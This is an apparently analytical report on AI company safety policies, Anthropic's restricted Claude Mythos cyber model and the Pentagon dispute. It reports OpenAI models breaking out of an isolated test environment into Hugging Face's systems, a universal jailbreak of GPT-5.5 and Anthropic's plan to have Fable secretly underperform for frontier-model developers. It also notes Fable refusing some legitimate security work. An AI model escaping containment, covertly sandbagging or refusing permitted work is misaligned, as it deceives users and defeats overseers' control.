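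Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, described in an appendix on competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. When a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation that worries most people who write about AI races.

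Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026). Firstpost reported that politics also played a part, as governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction in Washington. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

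The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up hard barriers to release and relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. He also credited the company for saying so openly, since breaking a commitment in public is more honest than breaking it silently just before a launch. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, saw arguments on both sides and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. This concern is reasonable because laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on policies like this one.

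Anthropic has revised the policy four more times without restoring the pause as an obligation. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.1 in April clarified that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.2 let the trustees request outside reviews. Version 3.4, in force since July, still has the appendix on competitors. The roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding holes in its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early, though Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it was met.

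### When a model reached the threshold

OpenAI had expected to update its framework again before any of its models became Critical, but on 7 August 2026, before it had done so, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

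The framework worked roughly as written, and the competitor clause played no part in what OpenAI announced. But the halt was partial, because some work on Astra continued in environments that met new security rules. OpenAI alone decided those rules were good enough. It formally rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. At the end of that month, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

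OpenAI reported that the pause brought great expense and delays to research, and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models used. The pause is ambiguous evidence of motive, however, because it followed an internal test in which other OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. A company that cared only about lawsuits and customers would also have tightened its security after that.

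Anthropic, meanwhile, had just published a 186-page risk report and said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this something of a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI. On 30 November Anthropic did delay its latest model by six weeks to work on security. Dario Amodei said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He presented the company's steps that month as voluntary.

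### How outsiders grade the policies

The most detailed public assessment of the policies predates Anthropic's rewrite. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They weighted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Vague phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

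| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Cohere came last with 8 per cent. A company that copied the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Outsiders can hardly show that a company has exceeded a limit it has not defined. The study also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification.

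These grades assess written policies, so a company that made strong commitments would score well even if it did not keep them. xAI did not follow its own policy when it released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results the policy called for. The scoring is also partly subjective, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. Assessments that also consider conduct can rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's project, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers wider safety practices, gave its highest grade in July 2025, a C+, to Anthropic.

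SaferAI has not scored version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Under SaferAI's method, dropping the firm commitment to pause should lower Anthropic's score for treating risks, while outside review might raise its score for governance.

### Does stopping alone hand over the lead?

Anthropic's case for version 3 assumes that if a careful developer paused, a careless one would overtake it. That depends partly on how long the pause lasts. A developer with a four-month lead can stop for two months and still be ahead, but after six months it will be two months behind. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, and OpenAI reached a similar point with Astra in August. The companies used different tests, so four months is only a rough measure of the gap between them. A gap of that size would still leave room for pauses like OpenAI's two weeks or Anthropic's six weeks.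 The argument is much stronger against an open-ended promise to wait until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's old policy made such a promise, but its footnote already allowed for a rival that went ahead without them. A company can also delay a release while it continues training, which reduces its revenue but preserves most of its technical lead.

Who would take the lead matters as much. SaferAI graded OpenAI's safety policy about as highly as Anthropic's, so on paper little safety would have been lost if OpenAI, Anthropic's closest American rival, had moved ahead in 2025. The loss would be greater if the new leader were xAI, or DeepSeek or Alibaba, neither of which had published a safety policy. Kaplan's term "competitors" covers all of these companies, and the strength of the argument depends on the least safe one that could realistically catch up.

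Restraint may also change what rivals do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to match it. He asks new recruits who were drawn by a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei has an interest in this story, but OpenAI's framework supports part of it. According to its footnotes, two of OpenAI's standard reports parallel Anthropic's, and Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Documentation practices have therefore spread between competitors, but it is harder to show that pauses do. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August, and its own incidents and security concerns could explain why it delayed a model in November.

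Amodei still rejects stopping altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But his account of influence is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind version 3. A unilateral promise has benefits beyond the harm it prevents directly if rivals copy restraint, and if they don't, the case for a safety-minded company at the frontier loses one of its main arguments.

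A promise that depends on competitors is also hard to check. OpenAI would have to confirm how well a rival guards its models, but rivals do not publish everything about their security. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies. An outsider would need to know more than that, including the state of several companies' unreleased models and what Anthropic believed about them. To check an unconditional promise, an outsider needs to know only whether the company went ahead without the safeguard. Outside inspectors at every frontier developer would make conditional promises easier to check. Both companies later backed proposals for slowing down together.

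### The race with China as a case against regulation

OpenAI had made a similar argument about the law a month before it published the competitor clause. In its submission of 13 March 2025 on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, it warned that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that DeepSeek had shown the American lead to be narrow. It argued that burdensome state laws would slow American companies and so benefit China, and proposed that developers who voluntarily partnered with the federal government get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. OpenAI, which newspapers and authors were suing for training on their work, also called the freedom to train on copyrighted material a matter of national security.

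The attempt to override state AI laws reached Congress in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had publicly opposed it and asked for a federal transparency rule instead, so frontier developers were divided. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

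*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the belief behind this campaign, that a country becomes safer by dropping its safeguards and winning the race. It calls this belief the Regulation Sacrifice. It argues that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safeguards, since the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. It also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Unregulated AI, it argues, threatens the country that builds it by making propaganda and biological weapons easier to produce, and eventually through systems nobody can control.

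A country with a narrow lead can lose it quickly, so the shrinking gap does not settle the matter. The critique is more convincing about the cost of compliance. California's law mostly requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety policies, and its fines are trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Such requirements seem unlikely to decide a contest with China. Conflicting rules in fifty states would be a heavier burden, but a single federal law could resolve those conflicts without removing the safeguards.

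If the problem with stopping alone is that rivals will not stop, the natural remedy is a rule that binds every developer. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies judge the safety of all frontier developers and that countries align their rules. OpenAI's position in spring 2025 was harder to defend, since it treated competition as a reason both to relax its own safeguards and to keep the states from imposing any. OpenAI could reply that American law does not bind Chinese developers. That is true, but it does not explain why American companies should not bind each other to common rules.

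OpenAI changed its position after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to act quickly and to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. It still asked for "harmonized frameworks", so OpenAI may have dropped its preference for voluntary frameworks but not its objection to a patchwork of state laws.

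## Claude Mythos Preview: a model limited to selected organisations, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's developers) in the previous few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said Mythos had found nearly all of them without human guidance and had written many exploits, programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take control of it.

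One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Anthropic attributed these results to the model's general skill at writing and reasoning about code, so other developers could expect the same abilities from their own models as those models improved.

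Outsiders could check little of this at first. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) explained that developers had fixed only about 1 per cent of the flaws and that Anthropic would not describe the rest. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the written details. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. A hash cannot show how serious a flaw is, or whether an older model would have found it too.

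### Who got access

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos in cyber defence. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos, which they could use to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

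Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

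The US government wanted Mythos too, although the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei went to the White House on 17 April, when the administration was seeking wider access to the model. By the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the label, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The National Security Agency already had the model.

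The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security concerns and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power.

Britain got early access through its AI Security Institute, which tested the model, but the European Union had to wait. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* contrasts this with OpenAI's offer to the Commission, whose spokesperson noted that its AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and could then secure access to Mythos. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic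 to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) named ENISA as the first EU agency to get access, but Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements.

The next day Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on any one of these new partners could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people. It also reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Finding flaws had become easier than confirming and fixing them, so Anthropic planned to shift its support towards repairs.

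On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Glasswing members an upgrade called Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A US government order soon interrupted access to both. Techzine later reported that neither ENISA nor the British institute had the latest version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and the White House were deciding which countries' hospitals and power grids could use the best model first.

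### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, capture the flag, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

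The other kind of test simulates an attack on a whole network. In The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's computers, which the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the equipment.

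Nobody defended the test networks, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute's testers also gave it a way in and told it to attack. They concluded that it could take over small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. The results still strongly support part of Anthropic's claim, because the testers did not depend on Anthropic's account of them. They provide weaker support for the claim that attracted the most attention, that Mythos could find old flaws in the world's most heavily examined software.

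### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, thought other models could do much of the same work. Its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, took the code from some of Anthropic's best examples of flaws Mythos had found and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Mythos had both found that flaw and written an exploit that used it to take full control of a machine. The smallest of the eight models cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than 0.5% of Mythos's input price.

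Fort acknowledged in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the OpenBSD flaw separated the models much more sharply. One open-weight OpenAI model worked out the whole flaw and proposed roughly the fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Alibaba's Qwen3, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort concluded that no single model is best at security work, and that the system around a model matters more than the model. A company could use cheap models to search everything instead of hoping that one expensive model looks in the right place.

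Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test prompted by a reader. He gave six of the models the FreeBSD code again, running each model three times on the flawed version and three times on the repaired one. Every model found the flaw in the old code every time, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, the models still reported a flaw. Three of the six did so in every run, so their perfect detection score means very little, because they would have reported a flaw either way. Only OpenAI's larger open-weight model was right about both versions in all its runs. If this two-thirds rate of false alarms were typical, a model that checked 1,000 sound functions (self-contained blocks of a program) would wrongly flag more than 600 of them for people to investigate.

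Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws in code, tried a harder version of the test. It gave five models, including the leading commercial models Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the whole file containing the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. Each model was run eight times on each file. In those 80 runs, a model named the right function as its main finding only three times, and never described the flaw completely. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting a different bug.

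The models performed much better when Semgrep supplied only the function containing the flaw. The three commercial models identified the FreeBSD function as flawed in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 described the whole flaw in one run and most of it in the other seven, while Gemini missed it in all eight. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) criticised AISLE for also giving its models revealing hints about how the flaws worked.

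The results differ mainly because AISLE had already located the relevant code for its models. They had to recognise a flaw in a short piece of code, sometimes with a hint, while Semgrep's models had to find it in a whole file. Fort made the same distinction and argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search automatically, as he believed Anthropic's did. Semgrep's own tools worked better when ordinary software first selected suspicious code for the model to examine, which partly supports his argument.

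AISLE's test is good evidence against the idea that only a restricted model can understand flaws like these. It doesn't show that small models would have found them unaided, and Fort did not claim it did. Semgrep's test makes Mythos look more unusual, because the best public models of early April mostly failed on whole files. But Semgrep used a simple prompt and eight attempts, whereas Anthropic had let Mythos run code, test its guesses and try again. Neither company could give Mythos the same task under the same conditions. Both also had commercial interests, and in May OpenAI named Semgrep as a partner in its own security programme.

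Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed Mythos's ability to find security flaws separately from its ability to exploit them. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but these organisations had also started to spend far more on looking for flaws.

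Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a useful test of Mythos because its maintainers had already scanned the code with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws matter. Those advantages are considerable, since the small models' false alarms were AISLE's biggest problem.

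### How long the lead lasted

At launch, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about 16 days later. On 30 April the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4 per cent on expert tasks and Mythos 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, and that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier also pointed out that anyone could use the OpenAI model.

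That comparison used an early version of Mythos. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, April | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
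| The Last Ones, May (newer Mythos) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May (newer Mythos) | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Months ahead of trend, Epoch AI (90% interval) | 7 (3 to 13) | 3 (1 to 5) |

Each model had only ten attempts, so even the gap between six successes and three could easily be luck. But the Cooling Tower result and Epoch AI's index also favour Mythos, so it probably was better, at least at exploiting flaws. Both models came out in the same month, so on Epoch AI's central estimates, a rival improving at the usual pace would need about four months to make up the difference, though the intervals around those estimates are wide.

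Anthropic's estimate was thus too long, but by less than the 16-day gap suggests. Defenders also had a little more time than the dates imply, because some partners had used Mythos for several weeks before the announcement. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months. That forecast is easier to defend than the original, which was about when the first rival would catch up.

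The institute's wider data make a long lead look unlikely. It measures the length of tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend. At that rate, the length would grow from one hour to almost six in a year. Holding back one model for a few months can allow time to fix flaws, but several companies will soon have models with similar abilities.

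### OpenAI's answer

In April, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He then announced on 30 April, in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*, that OpenAI would give its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders". OpenAI began a limited preview of the model on 7 May. OpenAI had an obvious interest in belittling a rival's launch, and it too presented a powerful security model as something only trusted people should use.

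But Anthropic had kept its model from the public, whereas OpenAI had already put GPT-5.5 on general sale, with filters that refuse dangerous requests, and restricted only the versions that refused less. Approved security workers could get one such version for tasks like analysing malicious software or demonstrating a known flaw. A smaller group, who might need to test an attack on a live system with its owner's permission, got GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that this preview was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer requests.

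OpenAI's approach depends on its safeguards working. In six hours, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of wording requests that got past the safeguards on every malicious request in OpenAI's test set. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked. Anyone who found a similar method before the update could have used much of the ability that OpenAI was reserving for vetted defenders. But no security catastrophe followed the public release of GPT-5.5, which is some evidence that Anthropic was too cautious, though Mythos was better at exploitation than GPT-5.5.

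By June the companies had much the same system. The public could use Fable 5, a filtered model, while approved organisations could use Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described how organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, since a security firm without the best model might fall behind a competitor that had it. OpenAI gave foreign governments and organisations more access. In late June it announced wider partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

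OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that month. The new version scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. According to Epoch AI, the best models already score close to the highest possible mark on CyberGym, so the result is weak evidence of which model was more dangerous.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic said it limited the release out of caution. Thousands of flaws were still unpatched, and a public model able to exploit them would have helped attackers before developers could release fixes. The test results make this fear reasonable. Anthropic's choice of partners is also consistent with it, since they run or maintain software that many people depend on.

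The speed of the later release is harder to explain. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that offering Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later. Fable sent hacking requests to a weaker model, so it did not openly offer those abilities, though it also refused some legitimate security work as a result. Anthropic could therefore say it had found a cruder solution without claiming to have solved the problem. But the public model still contained the abilities behind a filter, and OpenAI's experience had just shown how a filter could fail.

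Critics saw the restriction as publicity. Gary Marcus likened it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, and Fable's release two months later fitted that comparison. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, had some sympathy with this view, but Fable impressed him enough that he believed the caution was justified. Anthropic did get attention and a queue of eager customers. But the restriction was not purely publicity, because Anthropic made claims that a government laboratory could test, and the most important ones about exploitation held up. There was less support for the suggestion that defenders needed this particular model to find old flaws.

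Some people thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone. The best evidence was a draft post, reported by The Information, that Anthropic accidentally made public before the launch. In it, Anthropic described Mythos as "very expensive" to serve and said the model would need to be much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and Claude had become less reliable as demand exceeded its server capacity. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

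Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), but it was answering a report about adding more companies to Glasswing. It could have had enough capacity for 120 organisations and far too little for millions of users, so the statement does not contradict the draft. *Behold Mythos!* records that Fable 5 later cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is 60 per cent less than Mythos Preview. A cut that large suggests, though it does not prove, that Anthropic had made its models cheaper to run by the time it opened them to the public.

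A shortage of computers cannot fully explain the restriction. A company short only of capacity could have raised the price or opened a waiting list, and sold what it had to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead chose organisations whose software others relied on, and gave them credits. The shortage matters more for how much praise the company deserves. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. If the company could not have served many more customers anyway, it gave up much less business than the demand for Mythos implies, and the restriction is weaker evidence of its motives.

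Anthropic could also have wanted to win favour with large customers and the government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all Glasswing partners, sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Amazon has also invested in Anthropic. The credits were partly a free trial, after which participants could continue at full price. Still, a developer motivated only by caution would probably have invited these companies too, because they run so much of the world's software. The list of partners is therefore weak evidence of which motive mattered more.

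The benefit in Washington is easier to see. Anthropic argued in its announcement that the new dangers were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Agencies wanted the model, so within weeks the White House was looking for ways to work with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to shut out. But the White House blocked the expansion Anthropic had asked for, and its restrictions in June affected Anthropic but not OpenAI's comparable model. Anthropic therefore gained little if it restricted Mythos to please the government.

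In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson argued that Anthropic's safety reasons persuade people because the company believes them, and that they also keep turning out to be good for business. With Fable, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data it had promised some businesses it would not keep. It said it needed the records to catch jailbreaks and would not train on them.

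Anthropic also announced that Fable would perform worse, without telling the user, when someone used it to develop frontier language models. It justified this as a way to avoid speeding up developers who might have weaker safeguards, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After objections, Anthropic changed the measure so that Fable would pass such requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The measure was aimed directly at Anthropic's competitors, unlike the decision to restrict Mythos.

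## The US government against Anthropic: the Pentagon dispute and the Fable 5 export order

While Anthropic was choosing who could use Mythos, it was also in court over who decides how the American military may use Claude. The dispute began in January 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add the words "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

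### What "lawful" leaves out

Military competition was part of the Pentagon's case. In his AI strategy that January, Hegseth treated military AI as a race and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than relying on imperfectly aligned systems. By that reasoning, a supplier's veto could leave American forces with weaker tools than an opponent whose suppliers have no veto. The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, which another country may field first, than for surveillance of Americans, which does nothing to match a foreign army.

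The Pentagon also feared depending on a supplier that might resist its orders. Commanders who plan an operation around software need to know that it will run. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the Pentagon, wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

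Anthropic's position makes sense only if some lawful uses are dangerous. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from information already widely available, a threat that civil liberties law was not written to address. A promise to stay within the law might not prevent that. He also worries that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to refuse. Someone can accept both points and still think Congress rather than a contractor should write the missing rules.

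OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, and Sam Altman said the contract also reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. If those principles only restate existing law, OpenAI gave up the protection that Anthropic was insisting on. If they go further, Anthropic might have been able to get similar terms without a public dispute.

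### The label and the lawsuits

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove it. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted in April that they could still use it for other work.

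Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. One, a 2018 procurement law, lets an excluded company ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision. Anthropic did so on 9 March, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). In San Francisco, it challenged the designation made under the other law and accused the government of illegal retaliation.

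The San Francisco judge temporarily blocked that designation in March. She found no legal support for the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It did accept that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). For the time being, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not for the Pentagon.

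The courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings. In late August the San Francisco judge called the designation before her unlawful retaliation and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, finding ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion.

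Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree to. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

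### What the refusal cost and earned

The contract was small, with a ceiling of $200 million, or about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised sales at the end of February. The label was a bigger threat, because a company that does some work for the Pentagon may find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether than to keep it out of particular projects.

Replacing Claude also took the Pentagon longer than the 180 days, which ran out on 2 September. Nine days later, the department was still moving its classified work to other companies' models and expected to finish by October, according to Brandi Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic may find it hard to regain that work even if it wins in court.

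The refusal did not scare off investors. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, though nobody can say how much of that, if any, was due to the refusal. Refusing also gave Anthropic evidence for its claim that it keeps its word, which has some value to customers who worry about how a supplier will behave under pressure.

Anthropic's refusal to sign the Pentagon's contract is better evidence of its motives than its decision to restrict Mythos. A shortage of computing power may have forced it to restrict Mythos, but nothing prevented it from signing the contract. The Pentagon was a powerful customer and had set a deadline, so a company interested only in revenue would probably have signed. The refusal is not evidence that Anthropic was right about the two uses, or that a supplier should have the final say over them. Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to pause development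 two days earlier, so its firmness on military use did not mean it was equally firm on other issues.
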